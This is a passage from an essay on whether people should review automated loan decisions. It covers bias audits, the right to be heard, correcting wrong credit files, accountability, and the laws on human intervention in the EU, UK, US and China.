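Human review works poorly as the main defense against a biased model. A reviewer can remove bias by finding facts about an applicant that are relevant to repayment but missing from the model's data. A reviewer with the same facts as the model will probably leave much of its bias in place, and may add more if the decision allows for personal preference. The Commission's participants left much of the model's bias in place and added their own.

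Reviewing an application can also cost more than the loan would earn. Suppose a model overestimates every woman's default probability by 2 percentage points. It estimates 21% for 100 women whose true probability is 19%, and the lender refuses them. Each loan would have earned the lender 0.75 on average. If a review costs 1, as in the earlier example, reviewing these applications would lose money even if the officer recognized every mistake. An analyst can find the error by comparing predicted with actual defaults for thousands of women, and one correction to the model then fixes all 100 decisions.

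American law forbids the obvious correction, adding gender or race to the model. A lender could look for other facts that explain why groups with the same files repay at different rates, but Coots and colleagues don't know what those facts are or how easily a lender could collect them. They mention support from friends and family during hard times as one possibility. Officers at the Chinese small-business lender learned about such support by talking to borrowers, so interviews could help a lender find out which facts its model lacks, even if officers never overrule the model.

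Lenders that keep reviewers also need to audit the decisions that people and models make together, because a model can pass a bias test and reviewers can still override it in a biased way. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring these final decisions and giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, along with guidance on when to override.

A lender can check for discrimination by comparing officers' decisions on women and men to whom the model gave the same default probability. If officers overturn 12% of refusals for the men and 6% for the women, the lender should find out what the officers knew about the men. It should also compare loan sizes and interest rates, since the women in Peru received offers as often as the men but borrowed much less.

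Audits by race are harder to do well because American law generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race outside mortgage lending. Coots and colleagues therefore had to estimate race, largely from names. Such estimates can understate racial gaps, so a lender that finds no gap may still have one.

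## The applicant's claim to be heard by a person, and who answers for the decision

Even if a lender's audits show that human reviewers make its decisions no more accurate and no less biased, a refused applicant could still object that no person had considered her case. To assess that objection, suppose that the model always forecasts default better than any officer. The remaining arguments for human review concern how a lender should treat an applicant and who should answer to her when something goes wrong.

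### Judging one applicant on her own merits

A model gives the same default probability to everyone whose file contains the same data. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that this is true even of models designed to treat similar individuals alike, which still give each person the result that fits earlier people with the same features. Individual justice is the opposing ideal that a decision-maker should assess each person on her own qualities and circumstances. It goes back to Aristotle, who thought that on some matters it is "not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms".

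Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal, because people with identical files can differ in ways that ought to affect the decision. Nobody can list all those differences in advance and build them into a model, but a person can recognize an unexpected one and work out why it matters.

Suppose two applicants each missed four payments last year. One overspent, and the other was in the hospital after giving a kidney to her brother. If kidney donors with this record repay more often than other people with the same record, knowing about the donation improves the forecast, which is the usual reason to collect soft information. Anyone who appeals to individual justice has to argue further that the lender shouldn't hold the missed payments against her even if they predict default as well as anyone else's do.

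That claim is persuasive when the lender is deciding whether to waive her late fees or give her more time, since those decisions depend partly on whether she was to blame. It is much weaker when she applies for a new loan, because her good reason for falling behind does not help her pay the installments, just as effort does not help an applicant from a poor background pay them.

The American law professor Aziz Huq draws a similar line between predictions and findings about the past. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq borrows an example about a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner knows only the odds, while a friend walks past and sees that the screen is blue. Their evidence differs in kind, because if the screen had been another color, the friend would have noticed and the owner would still have believed it was blue. Huq sees no obvious objection to using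 group statistics for predictions, but allows that blaming someone may require evidence like the friend's. A lender that estimates a high probability of default is making a prediction, but one that puts a fraud marker on an applicant's file is accusing her, and should be able to support the accusation with evidence of what she did.

The usual reply to the argument from individual justice is that officers generalize too. An officer who expects the kidney donor to recover is thinking of other people who recovered from surgery. Officers also generalize less consistently than a model does. Huq reports that after the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Two kidney donors with the same file could similarly get different answers from two officers, and the one who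 was refused would hardly feel she had received justice.

Binns also recognizes that people may not have equal access to human judgment. Under the German traffic-light system, a kidney donor with a yellow light gets an analyst who can listen to her, but one with a red light may not.

The argument has weakened since Binns made it, because language models can read an applicant's letter and respond to a fact that nobody listed in advance. They still rely on patterns in what other people have written, so they don't fully satisfy the ideal, but neither does an officer who is trying to forecast repayment. Anyone who thinks a person must read the letter therefore has to explain what value that has beyond the information the reader gets from it.

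### Dignity, and its price in errors

One answer is that whoever refuses an application should be able to understand what the refusal means. A refusal can cause a family to lose a home or a business to close, and respect for the applicant arguably requires that understanding. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They add that relying on quantifiable data often changes the decision itself, because it leaves out whatever can't be counted.

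Huq doubts that a human decision is always more dignified than a machine's. An official who handles many cases may rank an applicant in a few minutes, discuss her failings and perhaps take a dislike to her. The applicant might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decision reflects what people are used to, and that the next generation may find machine decisions unremarkable.

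Huq's more serious objection is that human review can add errors that other people bear. In the earlier example about several lenders, a model wrongly refused 10% of reliable applicants and officers wrongly refused 20%. If a lender gave 1,000 reliable applicants a human decision out of respect for their dignity, 100 more of them would be refused a loan than if the model had decided. Those 100 could reasonably complain that the lender had put a form of respect they might not have wanted ahead of their interests.

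Huq concludes that where machines suit the task, people may be owed a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The term covers privacy, equality and fair procedure as well as statistical calibration. Huq would also keep machines out of decisions with a moral component. In lending, that would probably mean the model makes the forecast and people choose the cutoff and fairness measure.

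Huq's argument is about decisions by governments. Private lenders may not owe applicants less than governments do just because applicants can go to a competitor, since a competitor that buys the same credit file may refuse them for the same reason. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that private firms should have procedural duties too, partly because the people affected by their decisions have few alternatives.

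A lender can let the model decide and have a person talk to the applicant, which meets part of the claim to dignity without giving up accuracy. A doctor who explains a blood test can't change the result, yet few patients would call the conversation a sham. It would become one if the doctor pretended the result was open to discussion. An officer who can't change a refusal should therefore say so, then explain the refusal, listen, and suggest what the applicant could do next.

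### A refusal caused by someone else's debt

An applicant may care less about who made the decision than about getting a mistake fixed. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that American proposals for regulating AI focus on system-wide measures such as audits. They argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, including loan decisions. They would model it on due process, the procedural protection American law gives people against the government. One existing scheme they study lets customers dispute credit card charges, which suggests private companies can handle large numbers of complaints.

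Suppose a credit bureau has merged an applicant's file with that of a stranger who has the same name and an unpaid debt. Her default probability is really 8%, but with the debt in her file the model puts it at 35%, so the lender refuses her. On the terms of the earlier examples (a gain of 15 on a good loan and a loss of 60 on a bad one), the lender gives up an expected profit of 9. The model can make this error and still be perfectly calibrated, because a few corrupted files barely change its average over thousands of borrowers. She needs someone to correct her file, which a better forecaster would not do.

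| Step | What software can do | When it takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reason for the refusal | Name the debt that caused it | The applicant doesn't understand the notice |
| Show her the record | Display the creditor, date and amount | She can't use the website |
| Take her objection | Accept a form and documents | Her explanation doesn't fit the form |
| Check whose debt it is | Compare birth dates and addresses | The records conflict, as with a father and son at one address |
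| Correct the file | Delete the debt and notify the bureau | The bureau disputes the correction |
| Decide again | Rerun the model without the debt | She has a further objection that the model can't take into account |

Most of these steps can run automatically in a simple case. The person matters most at the fourth step, which establishes a fact about a debt, because the model's superior forecasting doesn't help with that. An officer who skips this step and only considers whether 35% is too risky will uphold the refusal.

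Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail, and each could happen to the applicant. The lender might give no reason for its decision. It might cite a poor credit history without letting her check the record. She might see the record but have nowhere to complain, or her complaint might go to a reviewer with no standard for deciding it. The bureau might also admit the error but leave the debt in her file.

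Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in credit, employment, housing and other fields. Among those with a final outcome, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that this pattern almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and which challengers obtain evidence. The figures therefore can't show how many refused applicants would win if they could see their records.

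Stewart proposes letting people change the inputs and see whether the decision changes, which would give them evidence without revealing the model. The applicant could remove the debt and see her default probability fall from 35% to 8%. That would prove that the debt caused the refusal, though she would still have to show that the debt wasn't hers. The same tool would let a dishonest applicant try different incomes until one produced an approval, so the lender would need documents before acting on any change.

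Errors in applicants' records may become more varied as lenders use more kinds of data. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes models that assess people with little credit history from their rent, utility bills and account activity. These models can help a reliable applicant who has never had a credit card. But if her landlord was late recording a payment, she could be refused a loan, and she might not think to check the landlord's records.

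### Review on request or in every case

A lender could look for wrong records by reviewing every refusal or only those that applicants challenge. The lender in the earlier example refuses 30,000 of its 100,000 applicants a year. Suppose it would have approved 600 of the refused applicants if their records had been correct, and each of those loans would have earned 9. A review takes half an hour and costs 1.

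Officers can rarely tell from the file alone that a debt belongs to someone else, so they might catch 20% of the errors if they review every refusal. When applicants complain and supply proof, officers might catch 90% of the errors in those cases. But if only a third of the 600 complain, the other 400 get no help. The last column shows the results if the lender prints the decisive record in the refusal notice, asks whether it is correct, and so doubles the number of requests.

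| | Every refusal | On request | On request, with the record in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 30,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Officers' hours | 15,000 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Wrong records among them | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Corrected | 120 | 180 | 360 |
| Profit after the cost of review | −28,920 | 120 | 240 |

These invented figures show why universal review can correct fewer errors than review on request while using twenty times the resources. The difference comes from what applicants know. Officers would correct more errors if they phoned all 30,000 people, but they have only 5,000 hours a year.

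One problem with review on request is that the people who ask for it don't always have a good case. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into it. Huq worries that an appeal designed for people like Taylor will also attract people whom the system rightly refused, and that reviewers can't easily tell the two apart. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's deserved low grades raised on appeal.

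In the second column of the table, 1,300 of the 1,500 requests come from applicants whose records don't explain the refusal. If sympathetic officers approve 130 of them, each with a 40% chance of default, 52 of the borrowers default. The lender loses an average of 15 per loan, which turns its gain of 120 into a loss of 1,830. The lender can avoid this by limiting the officer to deciding whether the record is right and then rerunning the model. That would protect the applicant with the stranger's debt without letting others persuade an officer to approve a loan they can't repay.

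Huq also considers allowing appeals only from people just over the threshold, but is skeptical even of that. Such a limit would be a mistake when the applicant's record is wrong. The applicant's 35% is far above the 20% cutoff because the error in her file is so serious.

Huq would prefer to spend the money on testing and improving the whole system. But Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which is about government AI, notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error. If three applicants report debts that belong to other people with the same name, the lender can search all its refusals for mismatched birth dates. That would help some of the 400 people who never complained, and who may be the least confident or least familiar with credit files.

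Complaints won't reveal errors in applicants' favor, because someone who gets a loan when their file is missing a large debt has no reason to object. The lender still needs to check a random sample of approvals, which it can do without the applicants' help.

### Who answers for the decision

Anyone a lender has wronged should be able to get an answer from whoever is responsible. A model can't apologize, pay compensation or lose its job. This may seem like a reason to have a named officer sign every decision, so that there is always someone to blame.

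The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the system, despite having had little control over what happened. An officer with 96 seconds per case, like the reviewer in the earlier example, could sign the refusal based on the stranger's debt without any real chance of noticing the error. Green also criticizes human oversight for shifting blame in this way.

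A fairer approach is to hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed. The bureau should answer for merging the two files. If the applicant sent proof and an officer ignored it, the officer is at fault, unless the officer had no time to read it, in which case the manager who set the workload is. The executives who bought a model without arranging for anyone to correct its data are responsible for that choice, even if they have never seen an individual application.

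The lender should usually pay the compensation. It has the money, it profits from the automation, and the applicant shouldn't have to work out which employee made the mistake. Liability also gives the lender a reason to fix whatever caused it. But a large bank might find it cheaper to pay an occasional claim than to repair its complaints process. That is the main reason to hold senior managers personally liable as well, since they can demand more staff, suspend a model or refuse to buy it, which a loan officer usually can't do.

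Personal liability can distort decisions if it covers only the mistakes that are easy to see. Suppose a manager expects a penalty worth 20 for each bad approval, on top of the lender's loss of 60. The manager's preferred cutoff falls from 20% to 15/95, or about 15.8%, and the lender starts refusing applicants who would have been profitable. Penalties for ignoring valid complaints about records would not have this effect. They would also be easier to apply fairly, because an investigator can establish whether a debt belonged to the applicant without knowing whether she would have repaid the loan.

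The argument from responsibility supports naming a person who controls the system. It gives little support to having an officer sign each decision, unless the officer has the time and authority to decide differently.

### Whether trust is a reason to involve a person

People may also accept a decision more readily when a person has taken part in it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this, from the field experiment on investment advice mentioned earlier, run with a large German savings bank. The customers were deciding whether to invest in other people's personal loans, not applying for credit themselves.

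First, 27 bankers assessed loans on their own, then saw the AI's risk ratings and gave final advice. Their final advice was not significantly more or less accurate than the AI's. The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and gave them 100 euros to invest or keep for each of ten loans. A lottery decided who received real payouts. The customers chose, received advice and chose again. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

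The analysis covers 130 customers. On the four loans where the AI alone and the banker with the AI had given identical advice, 79.2% of final decisions matched the advice when a banker had taken part, compared with 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as much as those who knew that the banker had used AI. This suggests that the difference didn't come from a belief that the two worked better together. Using a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to emotional trust. The effect was stronger for riskier investments.

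The customers benefited from following the advice because seven of the ten recommendations turned out to be right. But the banker's presence would presumably have made bad advice more persuasive too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that involving a person can reduce resistance to algorithms "for better or worse".

Unlike an investor, a refused applicant can't choose whether to follow the decision, only whether to challenge it. In the earlier example, a third of the people with wrong records asked for a review, and officers corrected 180 files. If a friendly phone call had persuaded half of those who asked that the refusal must be right, officers would have corrected only 90. The lender would have received fewer complaints and might have concluded that its customers were satisfied.

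People's acceptance of a decision is therefore a reason to involve a person only if that acceptance is justified. Huq cites research linking the chance to be heard by an official with greater obedience to the law afterward, and notes that other researchers have challenged that evidence. Even if the link is real, people may obey because the official treated them fairly or merely seemed to.

A lender could test which kind of trust its reviewers produce by telling a random half of refused applicants what the reviewer checked and had the power to change. If trust is much lower in that half, the reviewer was mainly providing reassurance. The lender should also check whether applicants with wrong records challenge refusals less often after speaking to a person than after receiving only a notice. If the conversation makes them less likely to challenge, the officer should start by asking whether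 the debt on their record is theirs.

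## What the law requires

The European Union and the United Kingdom give many refused applicants the right to have a person review the decision. American federal law entitles refused applicants to the reasons for the refusal and a way to correct their credit file, but not to human review. In some places, applicants lose rights if a loan officer took part in the decision.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

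Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the applicant explicitly consents.

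A lender that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision, according to the text quoted in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a legal commentary. The applicant has to ask for this, so the lender doesn't need to review every refusal. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

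The GDPR protects people, not companies. A baker who borrows as a sole trader can rely on Article 22, but a company she owns can't.

The word "solely" in Article 22 also gives lenders a way around it. If an officer signs each refusal, the lender can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated. Züger and colleagues note that the article has led organizations to include people in automated decisions as a formality.

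The EU's Court of Justice made this harder on December 7, 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the bureau described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency such as SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. SCHUFA's position was that only the bank made a decision. If that were right, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the bank didn't know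 how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, hadn't made the decision.

Züger and colleagues take the ruling to mean that a decision is still automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. The Court's reasoning supports this, but the case concerned a credit bureau's score, not a loan officer's sign-off, and the Court did not say how much reliance is too much. The blind test described earlier would give a lender some idea of how much its officers rely on the model.

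*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer can see.

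The applicant from the previous chapter, whose credit file contains a stranger's debt, could therefore learn that the debt raised her estimated default probability from 8% to 35%. She could see what to challenge without understanding the model.

Lawyers disagree about whether an automated decision can be "necessary" for a loan contract under Article 22 of the GDPR if a loan officer could have made it instead. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make clear that it can, though applicants would keep their right to human intervention. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The existing text applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

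### A broader right for consumer borrowers

The EU's new consumer credit rules close the loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an officer made the final decision.

Paragraph 8 defines human intervention as the right to:

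- request and obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision
- express her own point of view to the lender
- request a review of both the assessment and the lender's decision on the loan

If the lender rejects an application, paragraph 9 requires it to inform the applicant without delay, tell her that the assessment was automated, and explain how to get a human assessment and contest the decision. Where relevant, it must also refer her to debt advice. Paragraph 8 doesn't limit the right to human review to refusals, so a borrower approved for less than she wanted could apparently ask for a review too.

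The article sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify what authority the reviewer must have. An officer could glance at the file, agree with the model and close the case. Guillem Izquierdo argues in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing* that these safeguards may have only a limited effect for consumers.

Other parts of Article 18 give the applicant firmer protection. The lender must use relevant and accurate information and verify it appropriately. It can't base the assessment exclusively on credit history. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a stranger's debt has used inaccurate information, however good its model is. A reviewer who ignores the applicant's proof that the debt isn't hers is relying on the same inaccurate information.

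The reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy, because paragraph 6 allows lending only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. The assessment also can't use sensitive data such as health records. So although the kidney donor in the previous chapter has a right to give her side of the story, the officer may not be allowed to consider her surgery. The officer could still consider that she has returned to work and is earning her normal salary.

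The directive (European Union, 2023) doesn't cover business loans, mortgages or, in general, loans above €100,000. A mortgage applicant can still use the GDPR, and a separate 2014 EU directive requires the lender to tell her if it rejected her application through automated processing. For loans the 2023 directive covers, its preamble calls for consumers to have access to out-of-court dispute resolution, including for disputes about creditworthiness assessments. A rejected applicant could use this even without a loan contract.

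Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to tell consumers when an offer's price or other terms have been personalised automatically. That article alone doesn't entitle a consumer to a better offer or to have anyone reconsider the price.

Member states had to pass the necessary laws by November 20, 2025, and apply them from November 20, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2023). Some were late, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported on October 2 that the Commission had given Spain two months to adapt its law.

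Delays like this matter because a directive works through national law. If a country hasn't adopted the rules, an applicant generally can't enforce Article 18 against a private lender, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. She can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state. In any case, Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* that the directive needs both the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it.

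### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Like the GDPR, it covers assessments of people, not companies. It also doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it may not cover some of the German lenders' systems that employees called AI.

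Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias. A warning about relying on biased advice made no detectable difference in a European Commission experiment, so awareness alone may not achieve much. Under Article 26, a lender using a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

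None of this requires an officer to review each application. The oversight has to suit the system's risks and the way the lender uses it. The lender in the earlier examples, with 100,000 applications a year, could probably use supervision on the loop, with a team that monitors the results, investigates odd patterns and suspends the model if necessary.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation from the lender if a decision seriously affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't have to make a new one. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it will matter most for mortgages and other loans outside the consumer credit directive.

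The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate part of the Commission's package, moves that date to December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation in Article 86 will probably start on the later date too. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes credit scoring high-risk is postponed. Most of the duties won't apply to a credit model already in use before the later date unless its design changes significantly.

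### The British approach

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on February 5, 2026. A British lender no longer needs a contract, consent or special legal authority to automate a credit decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. It still needs a lawful basis for using the applicant's data, as it does for any other processing.

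The lender must give the applicant information about any significant decision it makes solely by automated means, and let her comment on the decision, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

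The applicant should therefore keep her rights even if an officer signs whatever the model recommends. But if an officer seriously considers the case before refusing her, these safeguards don't apply, so they give her no right to a second opinion. The table compares the British and EU rules for a consumer loan.

| Who decides | GDPR, Article 22 | EU directive, Article 18 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D |
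|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| An officer who signs whatever the model recommends | Probably applies, after SCHUFA | Applies | Applies |
| An officer who weighs the model's estimate against an interview | Probably doesn't apply | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| An officer who uses no automated processing | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

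The British rule makes sense if the aim is for a person to consider every contested case once. The EU directive also helps when that person makes a mistake or relies on the same bad credit file as the model.

British courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it. It is therefore less certain in the UK than in the EU that a credit bureau's production of a score counts as an automated decision.

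### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American federal law gives applicants who are refused credit no general right to have a person make or review the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can request them.

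A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and describe the main factors it actually considered, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group (NCLC, 2026). Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required credit score is not enough. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that lenders using complex algorithms couldn't rely solely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms, the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported. The bureau has since rescinded its guidance on AI refusals, but lenders must still give specific reasons.

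A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants whose credit reports contain errors. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute anything inaccurate. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and the lender has no duty to reconsider the application in the meantime.

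The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers business loans, with some differences for larger firms. The baker's company would have no right to human review under Article 22, but in the United States it could get the reasons for a refusal.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

American law also forbids lenders from discriminating by characteristics such as race and sex. Until 2026, federal credit rules recognized two ways to show that a lender had broken this law. One was disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of such a characteristic. The other was disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

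In the earlier example, one cutoff for everyone produced approval rates of 86.5% in group A and 68.1% in group B. Using the same cutoff isn't disparate treatment, but a challenger could use the gap in a disparate impact claim to make the lender justify its model. Forecasting repayment would be a strong justification, but the challenger could then point to a model that forecasts almost as well with a smaller gap, like the reweighed one in the Southern European study.

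On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The rule took effect on July 21. The CFPB presents the changes as clarifying what the statute already requires (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Regulation B had recognized an "effects test" since 1977, based on what Congress intended.

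The rule partly confirmed what the bureau was already doing. That spring, the bureau had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

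Lenders can still be held liable for unequal results, known as disparate impact, under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. They also remain liable for using a neutral fact as a stand-in for race or sex. The attorneys general of 14 states say in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal agencies can't change laws passed by Congress or the states.

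On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This was the second suit challenging the rule (Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

This dispute matters more for the people who oversee the system as a whole, who can see gaps in approval rates, than for loan officers. Because lenders face less risk of federal action over unintended gaps, they have less reason to pay anyone to look for them.

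On November 16, 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned of the risk that AI "reinforces biases in consumer lending", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Barr also said that developers struggle to make AI models explainable and legally precise. According to PYMNTS, rent and employment records can act as proxies for protected characteristics.

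The speech created no new right for applicants, and most of it concerned trading, cyberattacks and bank runs. But supervisors can put pressure on banks without a new law. Sexton (2026) reports in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* that by June, the Federal Reserve and another federal bank regulator were already asking banks hard questions about AI in lending.

### China's right to refuse automation

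Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers automated decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and interests. That person can demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made solely by automated means. The article also requires fair results and forbids unreasonable differences in price and other terms of trade.

The law doesn't list which decisions have a major effect, though refusing someone a home loan presumably does. Article 24 also doesn't specify what the person who takes over must know or be able to change. An applicant gains very little by rejecting an automated decision if an officer then copies the model's answer. Someone who wants a loan quickly may also hesitate to object before she knows whether the model would approve her.

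### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

Some financial regulators were losing confidence in human involvement as a safeguard in automated decisions while lawmakers were requiring it. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered overall accountability more important. The Japanese edition names Iosco, the international organization of securities regulators, instead of the Financial Stability Board.

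The officials were discussing generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. They warned that having people check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage its risks. They said a firm should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have before using AI. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants had raised similar concerns with the Bank of England in February.

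The warning applies less directly to a conventional credit model, which produces one probability that the lender can later compare with whether the borrower repaid. A generated loan memo is harder to score, and an officer who reads hundreds of them may miss an invented figure, though a rushed officer is a weak check on a conventional model too.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime already holds individuals accountable by making each senior manager at a bank responsible for a defined area of the business. Regulators can penalize a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that the regime fully solves the problem of accountability, because some AI tools now replace human decisions instead of assisting them. It may be hard to establish what steps would have been reasonable if a system behaved in a way nobody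 at the bank expected.

In October 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published *AI in financial services*, which collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from firms' live tests of AI. These examples could gradually show managers what regulators consider reasonable.

Holding a senior manager accountable for the whole credit process can't replace an applicant's legal right to human intervention. An excellent process might still wrongly refuse a few hundred people a year because of errors in their files. The manager would meet the officials' standard, but those applicants would still need someone to look at their documents. A British lender that relied on accountability alone would break Article 22C, which requires it to offer human intervention after a solely automated decision.

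### One refusal under three laws

Suppose the applicant with the stranger's debt applies online in December 2026 for a personal loan of 10,000 euros, pounds or dollars. The model estimates her default probability at 35%, and the lender's system refuses her without involving an officer. With a correct file, the estimate would have been 8%, below the 20% cutoff. For the EU column, assume she lives in a country that has adopted the consumer credit directive.

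| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lender must tell her | That it refused her, that the assessment was automated, and how to get a human assessment and contest the decision | That it made the decision automatically, and which credit bureau it relied on | The main reasons for the refusal, or that she can request them, and which bureau supplied the report |
| Can she get a person at the lender? | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | Federal law gives her no such right |
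| Can she make the lender review the decision? | Yes | Yes, by contesting it | No |
| How she corrects the file | She asks the bureau to correct it, and normally gets an answer within a month | She asks the bureau, which must tell her within 28 days what it has done | She disputes the debt, and the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate |
| Where she can complain | A dispute resolution body, the data protection authority or a court | The Financial Ombudsman Service, the data protection regulator or a court | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another regulator or a court |

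In the EU, an applicant who is refused credit asks the lender for an explanation and learns that a debt on her credit file caused the refusal. She sends proof that the debt belongs to someone else and requests a review. An officer checks her documents, removes the debt and reruns the model, which now approves her. She should also have the credit bureau correct its file, or the next lender may refuse her for the same reason.

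An applicant in Britain has much the same options. She can find out which credit bureau supplied the data, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. If the lender handles her complaint badly, she can take it to the ombudsman for free.

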